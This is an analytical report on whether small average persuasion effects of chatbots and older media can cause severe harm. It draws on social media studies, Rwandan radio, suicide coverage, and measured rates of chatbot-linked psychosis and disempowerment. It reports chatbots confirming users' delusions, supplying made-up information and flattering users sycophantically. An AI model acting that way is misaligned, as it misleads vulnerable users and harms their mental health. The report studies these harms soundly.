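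### The Amsterdam group's reply

In *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) replied to Johannes and colleagues that researchers can learn about both groups and individuals by surveying a large sample many times. They concede that the test used in the 2020 study is a weak way to tell real variation from noise, because letting effects differ between people almost always improves a model's fit. Their later studies therefore used a different model, which also estimates the uncertainty of each person's effect, and set the smallest effect that would count before analysing the data.

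They report that with fewer than 50 surveys, a person's effect is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.20. The pupils in the 2020 study averaged 35 surveys, and about four of the six who felt worse had estimates weaker than that.

In the larger sample, the average effect of browsing on happiness was zero. Using a cut-off of 0.05 this time, the researchers counted 20% of teenagers as negatively affected and 20% as positively affected. Only 5% had a significantly negative effect and 3% a significantly positive one, so most of the teenagers in the two affected groups were uncertain cases. The average is more informative for some other outcomes. For example, social media use increased distraction by 0.18 on average, and 76% of teenagers showed an effect in that direction.

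The group can also point to envy as a moderator. Browsing had a negative effect on 25% of the teenagers whom it made envious, compared with 13% of the others. The critics had asked for this kind of evidence, but the difference was small, and envy may be part of the harm rather than a trait that predicts it.

The group also argues that many averages in media research can mislead because they compare heavy users with light users. In the Amsterdam data, teenagers who browsed more than others were less happy (−0.12), but a given teenager was on average no less happy after browsing more than usual. This is a good reason to distrust such comparisons, but not averages from randomised experiments.

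The group's claim that the average fits hardly anyone is weaker. *Person-Specific Media Effects* (2024), a book chapter on the same research, concludes that the average matched the effect in only a small minority of respondents. In the reply, Valkenburg and colleagues put that share at 9% for browsing, counting teenagers whose estimates fell within the 95% interval around the average. But that interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, not how much people differ. With a million teenagers, it would be so narrow that almost none of their estimates would fall inside it, even if they all responded in nearly the same way.

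Valkenburg and colleagues suggest that, even on a conservative reading, 5% of young people experience negative effects on their well-being. They apply this to 75 million young Americans and conclude that nearly four million may be at risk of mental health problems. The 5% is better supported than the original 10% because it counts only people whose estimates are clearly below zero. The rest of the argument is much weaker. The 75 million must include small children, whereas the study followed Dutch teenagers. The study also measured how happy they felt from one survey to the next, and a brief dip in happiness is much less serious than a mental health problem.

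### Do the same people stay susceptible?

If some teenagers are reliably vulnerable, they should still be vulnerable a few months later. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable*, tested this with 297 teenagers who took part in two three-week studies, one in late 2019 and one in June 2020. They estimated the effect on each teenager in both studies and calculated how closely the two sets of estimates agreed.

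| Outcome | Correlation between the two sets of effects | Moved to a different category | Negative both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 51% | 3% |
| Self-esteem | 0.25 | 49% | 9% |
| Closeness to friends | 0.05 | 68% | not reported |

The apparent effect of social media on the teenagers did not last from the first study to the second. Their average happiness was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two studies.

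One explanation is that susceptibility really changes. Pouwels and colleagues note that social media may feel good during a romance and bad after a break-up, and the first Covid lockdown came between the two studies. The other explanation is noise. If three quarters of the variation in each set of estimates were noise, even perfectly stable effects would correlate at only 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that measurement error may have made the effects look less stable than they are, and they asked about social media use slightly differently in the second study.

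Some teenagers would fall in the negative group twice even if the two sets of estimates were unrelated. Assuming bell curves with the reported averages and standard deviations, about 3% would do so for happiness and 6% for self-esteem, compared with the observed 3% and 9%. The study therefore shows no sign of a lasting vulnerable group for happiness and a modest sign of one for self-esteem. Pouwels and colleagues warn against designing help for particular teenagers based on a single three-week study.

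### What carries over to AI persuasion

The Amsterdam research supports the limited point that an average need not describe anyone. An average of zero for browsing can occur when some teenagers feel better and others worse, and the later studies provide reasonable evidence that the associations do differ between teenagers. A chatbot whose average effect is small may also affect people differently.

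But a small average effect is not evidence that users differ. To establish that, researchers have to show that responses vary more than noise alone would explain, and preferably that the same kinds of people respond strongly in a new sample. Researchers looked for such differences between groups of voters in the experiments on political advertisements and found little. A list of the users whose opinions moved furthest during a study would not show that users differ, because noise would produce such a list even if everyone responded identically, as in the example of the 1,000 teenagers.

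The critics' case also has limits. The reanalysis found too little evidence to tell whether social media affected 62 of the 63 pupils, which does not show that it had no effect on them. Likewise, persuasion studies that find no significant differences between users do not show that there are none.

Repeated measurement will also be harder to use for persuasion than for mood. A teenager's happiness can fall after an hour of scrolling and recover by the next survey, so each hour provides a fairly fresh test. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory may stay convinced, in which case researchers cannot repeat the test. They could use a new topic each time, but that would measure how persuadable the person is in general, and someone who is hard to persuade about most things may still be vulnerable on one subject.

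## How can a small average shift cause serious harm?

A small average shift can cause serious harm through scale, when tiny changes add up across very many people. It can also push people already close to a dangerous threshold across it. A third route is concentration, when a few people change a great deal and most don't change at all. Only concentration requires people to respond very differently from one another, so a small average shift could be dangerous even if everyone responded alike. Each route depends on assumptions that people often leave unstated, and a safeguard against one may do little about another.

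### Many people, each moved a little

The calculation for scale is a single multiplication:

change in a side's share = share of voters reached × effect on those reached

Suppose that 2% of voters have a conversation that wins over 21 in every 100 of them, the same effect as the open conversation about universal basic income. In an electorate of ten million, 200,000 people would have the conversation and the side it favors would gain 42,000 votes, or 0.42 percentage points. If all of those votes came from a single rival, the gap between the two sides would change by 0.84 points. That could reverse a result of 50.3% to 49.7%, but not one of 51% to 49%.

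A large reach can make up for a weak effect, as the last row of this table shows.

| Hypothetical case | Share of voters reached | Effect on those reached | Change in the side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, full effect on election day | 2% | 21 points | 0.42 points |
| Open conversation, half the effect left on election day | 2% | 10.5 points | 0.21 points |
| Covert argument in a chatbot that half of voters use | 50% | 1 point | 0.50 points |

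All three rows use high estimates of the chatbot's influence. The effects come from an issue on which opinions move easily, and the true effect of covert argument may be zero. Reaching 2% of voters would also be hard, given how few people responded to the chatbot that Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta.

The calculation also assumes that the rival party does nothing. If the rival party holds half as many equally effective conversations, the change halves, and if it holds as many, the change disappears. It is reasonable to expect a response like this when parties run their own chatbots. It is less reasonable when a company slants a chatbot that voters of all parties already use, because the rival party cannot put its own arguments into the same conversations.

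A small shift changes an election's outcome only if the result is close, but other harms add up person by person. If a chatbot used by 50 million adults lowered their vaccination rate by 0.1 percentage points, 50,000 more people would go unvaccinated. But a persuasion experiment of the usual size could not reliably detect an effect that small.

### A small push near a threshold

Some harms happen only when a belief or feeling becomes strong enough. Someone may suspect for years that a neighbour is spying and do nothing, then become sure enough to confront him. Suppose the strength of such suspicions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and people act once they are more than 3 standard deviations above the average. About 1,350 people in a million would already be past that point.

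Now suppose a chatbot makes everyone more suspicious by 0.034 SD, the average effect of covert argument in the field experiment. Everyone who started above 2.966 SD is now past the threshold. That is about 1,509 people in a million, 159 (12%) more than before. A shift of 0.36 SD, the effect of the open conversation, would roughly triple the original number.

| Harm begins at | People past it, per million | After a shift of 0.034 SD | After a shift of 0.36 SD |
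|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 22,750 | 24,649 (up 8%) | 50,500 (2.2 times as many) |
| 3 SD | 1,350 | 1,509 (up 12%) | 4,145 (3.1 times as many) |
| 4 SD | 32 | 37 (up 15%) | 136 (4.3 times as many) |

The rarer the harm, the larger the percentage increase, although the number of extra people falls. The percentages depend on the bell curve, which thins out very quickly at its ends. In a distribution with thicker tails, such as the Laplace distribution, the smaller shift would add only 5% at any of these thresholds.

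There also has to be a real threshold for harm. All 159 people started within 0.034 SD of it, and their suspicions are hardly stronger than before. If crossing the threshold means they attack someone or stop taking a medication, the small shift does serious harm. But if harm grows gradually with suspicion, they are only slightly worse off, like everyone else.

The most doubtful assumption is that people near the threshold move as far as everyone else. Suppose that people more than 2 SD above the average, about 2.3% of the population, don't move at all because their minds are made up. The average shift falls only from 0.034 to 0.033 SD, but nobody crosses the threshold. If these people instead move ten times as far as the others, the average shift is 0.041 SD, but about 2,560 more people per million cross the threshold. The field experiment could not have distinguished these cases because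 its standard error was 0.018 SD.

The experiment's chatbot also argued against participants' existing views, which would pull people with extreme views towards the middle, whereas a chatbot that agrees with its users would make those views more extreme. The 0.034 SD figure illustrates the arithmetic, but it is not a prediction of how many people a real chatbot would push into acting on a suspicion.

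### A few people moved a long way

An average shift of 0.034 SD could also arise if 1.1% of people moved by 3 SD and nobody else moved. In a million people, about 11,300 would move. If they were selected at random, half would start above the average and so end up past the 3 SD threshold. That is about 5,650 new cases, compared with 159 when everyone moves equally.

Suppose, in a less extreme version, that a chatbot makes some people more suspicious and others less, so that the average stays the same but the spread grows by 5%. The number of people past 3 SD then rises from 1,350 to about 2,140 in a million, a 58% increase. If the effects on individuals were unrelated to how suspicious people were at first, those effects would need an SD of about 0.32 to widen the spread this much. With 1,100 people in each group, researchers would struggle to distinguish a 5% difference in spread from chance.

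The spread of responses may therefore matter more than the average when assessing the risk of rare, severe harm, though these calculations are not evidence that people's responses actually vary this much.

### Protecting everyone or protecting the few

Doctors face a similar choice when they try to prevent disease. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in the 1980s that they naturally look for people at high risk and treat them, but that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. In the data he used, mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk, but they accounted for only 1% of births and 13% of the babies with the condition. Mothers under 30 had a risk of less than one in 1,000, but they had half of the babies with the condition because there were so many of these mothers.

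Rose therefore favoured measures that lower everyone's risk a little, where the cause is known and removable. He estimated that a modest 10 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure across a whole population would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. Such measures can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. For example, most people who wear a seat belt would have been fine without it.

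The same reasoning applies to chatbots, but the benefit of protecting vulnerable users depends on how much the risks differ. In a hypothetical population of 100 million users, 1% are vulnerable, and the other 99% each have a one in a million chance of severe harm, which produces 99 cases. If the vulnerable users' risk is one in 20,000, they account for 50 cases, and fully protecting them would prevent only about a third of the harm. If their risk is one in 1,000, they account for 1,000 cases, and fully protecting them would prevent about 90%. The two groups produce equal numbers of cases when the vulnerable users' risk is 99 times that of the others.

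Finding the vulnerable users is a separate problem. In a British study of heart disease that Rose cited, the 15% of men with the main risk factors had 32% of the heart attacks over five years, so most heart attacks happened to other men. Of the men with the risk factors, 93% did not have a heart attack in that time. A company that used chat logs to predict which users would come to harm would probably also miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

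Rose also warned that researchers easily overlook a cause that everyone is exposed to. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic. Likewise, if nearly everyone used the same chatbot, comparing users who came to harm with users who didn't would mainly show who was vulnerable and would show little about what the chatbot contributed.

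But treating everyone has risks too. Rose described a trial of a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. A safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse to discuss medication would affect millions of people who only wanted to check a dose, and some of them might be worse off without an answer.

Different routes to harm therefore need different remedies. Halving a chatbot's average effect would halve any harm that comes from scale, and would roughly halve the number of people pushed over a threshold if everyone shifted by the same amount. It might not help the few users who respond unusually. A chatbot that recognises signs of a crisis would help them more, but it could still affect the result of an election. Where harm depends on crossing a threshold, it may also be possible to make the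 last step harder, for example by having a pharmacist call anyone who stops collecting a prescription.

### Do small effects add up over time?

All the calculations so far concern one shift at one time. People who think small effects matter often add that a chatbot can repeat its influence, and they can draw on a well-known argument from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much a batter's skill matters in a single attempt to hit the ball. He measured this as the share of variance explained, where variance is the square of the SD. With batters averaging 0.270 hits per attempt and an SD of 0.025 between them, the answer is:

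0.025² ÷ (0.270 × 0.730) ≈ 0.003

Skill explains about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a baseball batter gets a hit in a single attempt. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, the median of their 61 answers was 25%. They still had reason to think that skill matters, because its effect accumulates over a season. By the same formula, skill explains about 61% of the differences between batters' averages after 500 attempts each. Abelson listed the persuasive effects of advertising among the processes that might accumulate in this way.

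The analogy fits persuasion imperfectly. A good batter's advantage becomes easier to see over a season, without growing, because luck averages out and earlier hits still count. But a change of opinion can fade, and the next person someone talks to can reverse it.

Fading limits accumulation without ruling it out. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Suppose that someone has the same conversation every month, that each one has the same effect as the first, and that 40% of the total survives each time. The total effect then approaches:

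1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

Even after years of monthly conversations, this person has moved less than twice as far as after one. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the total shift levels off at about five times the first effect, and with daily ones at about 33 times. These limits would be higher if part of the effect never faded, and lower if people got bored with the argument or began to resist it, which seems likely by the tenth repetition.

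Psychologists have argued about small effects more generally since Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow defended them as the "indispensable foundation" of their science. They pointed out that an effect can matter more as it accumulates over time or reaches a large population. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, agree that researchers should not dismiss an effect just because it is small, but worry that researchers now accept every effect as important. By February 2022, 48 publications had cited the argument by Götz and colleagues, and 31 of them had used it to justify the importance of an effect without considering any reason why that effect might not matter.

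Anvari and colleagues list several such reasons. People get used to a stimulus, resist attempts to change them, or return to their usual state, as happiness often does after a change in life circumstances. An effect can also depend on the setting. American programmes to improve marriages were based on research with middle-class couples. When the programmes were used with poorer couples at eight sites, they had a positive effect at one site, no effect at six and a negative effect at one.

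But an effect can also spread from person to person. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote also affected whether their close friends voted. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who calls an effect important or unimportant to say which of these processes will operate and why the opposing ones will be weaker. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, another reply to Götz and colleagues, similarly calls for evidence, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong.

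By that standard, the case that small political effects of chatbots accumulate is still weak. For them to accumulate, the same person must hear one side repeatedly, keep part of each change, and hear little from the other side. The field experiment found no sign of accumulation, but it was a weak test. The best evidence for accumulation comes from the Fox News studies. The case against it is also incomplete, because nobody has run a comparable test on private beliefs that go unchallenged.

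### News coverage of suicides

Evidence from older media shows that a message can be linked to severe harm even when almost everyone who receives it is unharmed. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news reports of a suicide, with at most two months of follow-up. Its main analyses combined the 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias. Suicides rose by 13% on average after reports of a celebrity's suicide, over a period of 28 days according to the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020). When the reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

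In a country with 12 suicides a year per 100,000 people, a 13% rise over 28 days means about one extra death for every 840,000 people, or about 70 deaths in a population of 60 million. A survey experiment that showed such reports to a few thousand people would almost certainly record no deaths, and would probably find little change in the average person's attitudes.

These figures are uncertain because results varied widely between the studies, and there were signs that studies finding no link were less likely to be published. Researchers also cannot run a randomized experiment to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself. More popular celebrities get more coverage, but their deaths also cause more grief, and some people might be affected however newspapers reported the death. The larger rise in deaths by the reported method suggests that the details of the coverage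 matter. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of those people might otherwise have died by another method, but such switching could not explain a rise in total deaths.

*The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers, the vast majority of which treated the link between media coverage and suicides as real and causal. It also found that coverage can be protective, and that people are more likely to imitate someone of their own nationality, age or sex. The imitation finding suggests that the harm falls more on some people than others, but national death counts cannot show whether the extra deaths came from a few people at very high risk or from many at slightly raised risk.

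Newsrooms can't tell which readers are at risk, so guidelines on reporting suicide recommend changing the story for all readers, for example by leaving out the method. Other readers lose very little. When a change has almost no downside for most people, making it for everyone can be sensible even if only a few will benefit.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged its listeners to kill them. Many people have blamed the station for much of the violence, but comparing listeners with non-listeners would not show its effect, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in.

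Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to avoid this problem. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal, and whether it does should be unrelated to how violent the village would otherwise have been. He calculated RTLM's coverage in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts.

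A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM radio coverage raised participation in the Rwandan genocide by 12–13%. Coverage by the government's much less extreme Radio Rwanda had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone does not seem to explain the result. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of all those prosecuted.

The effect was larger for the militias. He attributed about 29% of their participation, or 22,000 people, to the station. About 6,000 joined because of coverage in their own village and 16,000 because of coverage in nearby villages. Militia violence appeared not to rise with coverage until a large part of the village could receive the station, and then to rise sharply. The estimates behind this pattern are imprecise, so it is much less certain than the overall effect.

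In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus had earlier concluded that the station's effects were real but marginal. The places where the killing began earliest did not match any plausible broadcast range, and the most extreme surviving broadcasts came after most of the killing. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person.

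These findings are strong evidence that radio neither started the genocide nor drove most people to join it. They conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. If 10% of participants joined because of the station, most perpetrators would truthfully deny its influence, including people recruited by a neighbour who had listened. Straus also found that the minority who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more likely to be leaders, though they may have been the most violent to begin with.

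*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, also disputes the measurement, pointing out that reception is not the same as listening. People gathered where the signal was good, so a village with 20% coverage could have had many more listeners than that. This casts doubt on the national total of 51,000, which depends on what would have happened without any broadcasts. It is less of a problem for the comparison between villages, which measures the effect of reception whatever people's listening habits were.

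The article also reports that leaving reception out of the model hardly changed how well it predicted violence. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because Abelson's batting example shows that a real influence can explain very little of the variation. Much larger differences between villages could easily hide an effect of 12–13%. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of violence, although Yanagizawa-Drott found a similar pattern in a household survey of deaths among children and adult offspring.

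If listeners recruit people in neighbouring villages who never heard the broadcast, violence rises among both listeners and non-listeners, so the average treatment effect understates what the broadcast did. Most of the extra militia members in Rwanda joined through this kind of spread, which an experiment on isolated individuals talking to a chatbot would not detect.

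## How often do chatbot conversations lead to severe harm?

Nobody yet knows how often chatbot conversations cause severe harm. AI companies have found worrying signs in well below 1% of conversations and users, but that is still a great many people when hundreds of millions use a chatbot. Psychiatrists have found a few dozen patients whose illness seemed to get worse with chatbot use. These counts measure different things, and none includes a comparison to show how many of these people would have been unwell anyway.

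### One and a half million conversations with Claude

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had AI models rate about 1.5 million conversations that people held with Anthropic's Claude during roughly a week in December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. To protect users' privacy, they did not read the conversations themselves. The process had four steps:

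1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.
3. Where the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.
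4. Opus summarised the conversations, and the researchers grouped the summaries to find common patterns.

| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
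| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The third column shows only the potential for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a chat log what someone went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues compare this with seeing a doctor. A patient relies on the doctor for prescriptions and for an understanding of the illness, so the doctor could do great harm, but whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor behaves.

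The last column is closer to measuring harm, and it covers conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. Based on the moderate rates in Anthropic's summary of the research, about one in ten conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs showed signs that the user had adopted the distortion. For actions, the rate was about one in 50. The consequences ranged from cancelled subscriptions to ended relationships, lost money and legal trouble.

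Sharma and colleagues think actual harm is probably more common than they measured, because they could detect it only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. But Opus, the AI rater, may sometimes have seen harm where there was none. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings in the researchers' check, but it could still have confused moderate with severe. Moderate potential to distort beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated a tenth of those as severe, they would account for more than half of the severe cases.

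The rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. About 40% of all conversations involved software. If almost none of the severe cases did, leaving those conversations out would raise the rate for beliefs from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 780, though no user would be worse off. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate than Claude.

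In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often including expressions of regret, of having acted against their own values or judgement. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that relies on complaints would therefore miss many of these false beliefs.

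Favourable ratings could also teach a chatbot to give disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies so that a chatbot can learn to give the higher-scoring ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers and used the model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the model did little to discourage them.

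In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Chatbots may have had a worse influence, but people may also have become more willing to confide in them. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary errors to complain about, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

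OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and a partly overlapping 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These still appear to be the company's latest figures of this kind.

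ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so the percentages correspond each week to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning. These are estimates of how many people in apparent crisis use ChatGPT, not of how many it has harmed, and it may have helped some of them.

OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when the signs it looks for are rare. Suppose that 300 users in a million actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80% of them finds 240. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, that adds about 500 people, for a total of 0.074% of users. This hypothetical total almost exactly matches OpenAI's percentage, although about two thirds of the people flagged are false positives.

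*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives an idea of how often automated labels are wrong. Moore, Anthis and colleagues used an AI model to label messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. The model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers who read them agreed with the label on 69. It flagged 133 as expressing violent thoughts, and they agreed on only 82. Among ordinary users, who express such thoughts far less often, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged messages.

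OpenAI also reports that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by about 65%. This improvement does not show how the users fared. The clinicians who judged such replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### Cases people have reported

Other evidence comes from people who say a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that supports them, has helped 357 people since March 2025, according to The Logic. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the project's support group has about 400 members. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about their patients' chatbot use, and over 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating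 How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Many also mentioned benefits, such as patients understanding their diagnoses better.

These numbers can't simply be added together, because one person could easily appear in a support group, a news article, a lawsuit and a research paper. The Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, and some of the 19 had also told their stories to journalists.

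News coverage also gives a distorted picture of what usually happens. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a review of 71 news articles that covered only 36 cases. The reviewers found that the articles concentrated on suicides and hospital admissions and often blamed the chatbot on limited evidence. Milder cases, such as a user who briefly half believes a strange theory, are unlikely to make the news.

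Case reports are still valuable because they show that a harm can happen, though not how often, and they can include details that a survey would miss. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause of the patient's psychosis. A newspaper might have reported that AI caused it.

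### What psychiatric records show

Hospital records avoid some of these problems, because the patients did not volunteer for a study of chatbots. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After reading the notes, they were left with 73 patients:

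- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis.
- 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes did not mention any chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to get worse were 0.013% of everyone in the records, or about one in 7,700. The chatbot appeared to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them. The researchers thought it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

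Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients with unrelated chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. This is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis first appears, which would make them more likely to learn about chatbot use.

Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. But more than half of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. Chatbot use was also growing quickly, which could explain many of the other eight or so.

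Moore and colleagues cite a similar review of psychiatric notes on about 54,000 patients in Denmark, which identified 38 whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Eleven of them had delusions, and others had problems such as self-harm or eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example as company when they were lonely. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes of possible harm became clearly more frequent over time, though clinicians may also have become more likely to mention chatbots once they had heard of the problem.

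Both reviews probably missed many cases, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and some people never seek treatment. The reviews may also have included patients whose chatbot use made no difference, since a note can record only what the patient and clinician believed.

### Rates per conversation, per user and per patient

Several of the rates look similar when they are set side by side.

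| Who counted | What they counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Claude conversations in about a week |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | 0.01% | Messages |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use | 0.013% | Mental health patients over about 40 months |
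| Danish psychiatric notes | Patients with possible harm of any kind | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients over almost three years |

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but the resemblance is a coincidence. Their rate is for psychiatric patients over more than three years, and many of those patients may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI's rates are for the users of one chatbot and the messages they send. OpenAI's own two figures for psychosis and mania differ by a factor of seven only because one counts people and the other counts messages.

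Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per user requires two assumptions, one about how many conversations each user has and one about how the severe ones are distributed. Suppose that every Claude user has ten conversations a week. If severe conversations happened to users entirely at random, the share of users with at least one in a week would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76%

That is about one user in 130. But suppose instead that a few users account for all the severe conversations and never have any other kind. The share is then only 0.076%, or one in 1,300. The gap grows over a year:

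| How severe conversations are distributed | Users affected in a week | Users affected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all users | 1 in 130 | 1 in 3 |
| Always the same users, in every conversation | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,300 |

The same rate per conversation could therefore mean that a third of users have such a conversation each year, or fewer than one in a thousand. The true share is probably much closer to the figure in the second row than to a third, because conversations with already vulnerable people more often had the potential for harm. But Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell how many belonged to the same person.

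Weekly figures have the same problem, because multiplying them by 52 may count the same person 52 times. If 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people every week.

### How many people would have been ill anyway?

Psychosis and suicide were common before chatbots existed. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, which is more than four times the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI could therefore see hundreds of thousands of users with these signs even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill.

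New cases of psychosis would also occur among chatbot users by coincidence. Studies of whole populations tend to find that about 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, 800 million users would have 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. If one in 500 of these people had been absorbed in conversations with ChatGPT and later blamed it, there would be 400 reports a year, which is about the number of members in the Human Line Project's support group.

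The same numbers are also consistent with a great deal of harm. If chatbots increased first episodes by only 5%, they would cause 10,000 extra cases a year. The case collections so far are too small and too selective to distinguish such an increase from no effect.

Suicide raises the same difficulty. At an annual rate of 12 deaths per 100,000 people, about 96,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 1,800 a week. Many of them would have talked with a chatbot shortly before, simply because so many people do. Some would have told it about their suicidal thoughts, which would leave a distressing chat log whether or not the chatbot influenced them.

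Distress can also lead people to chatbots. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep little and talk for hours, and a chatbot is always available. Someone who is becoming suspicious of friends and family may prefer to confide in a machine. In both cases, heavy use would come before the crisis without causing it. But this explanation doesn't fit everyone. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes interviews with nine people who had experienced delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a chatbot affirms a user's growing confidence in a false belief. More than half said they had first come to chatbots for work and practical tasks.

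People can also have delusions about AI that AI did not cause. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of a delusion about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires leading to the patient's bed. The Tennessee records included equal numbers of patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use and patients whose psychosis seemed to get worse with a chatbot.

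### What a chat log can show

The strongest evidence in individual cases comes from chat logs that show a belief developing. One person Moore and colleagues studied began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. That belief could hardly have taken the same form without the chatbot, but it is much harder to know whether the person would have developed some other delusion instead.

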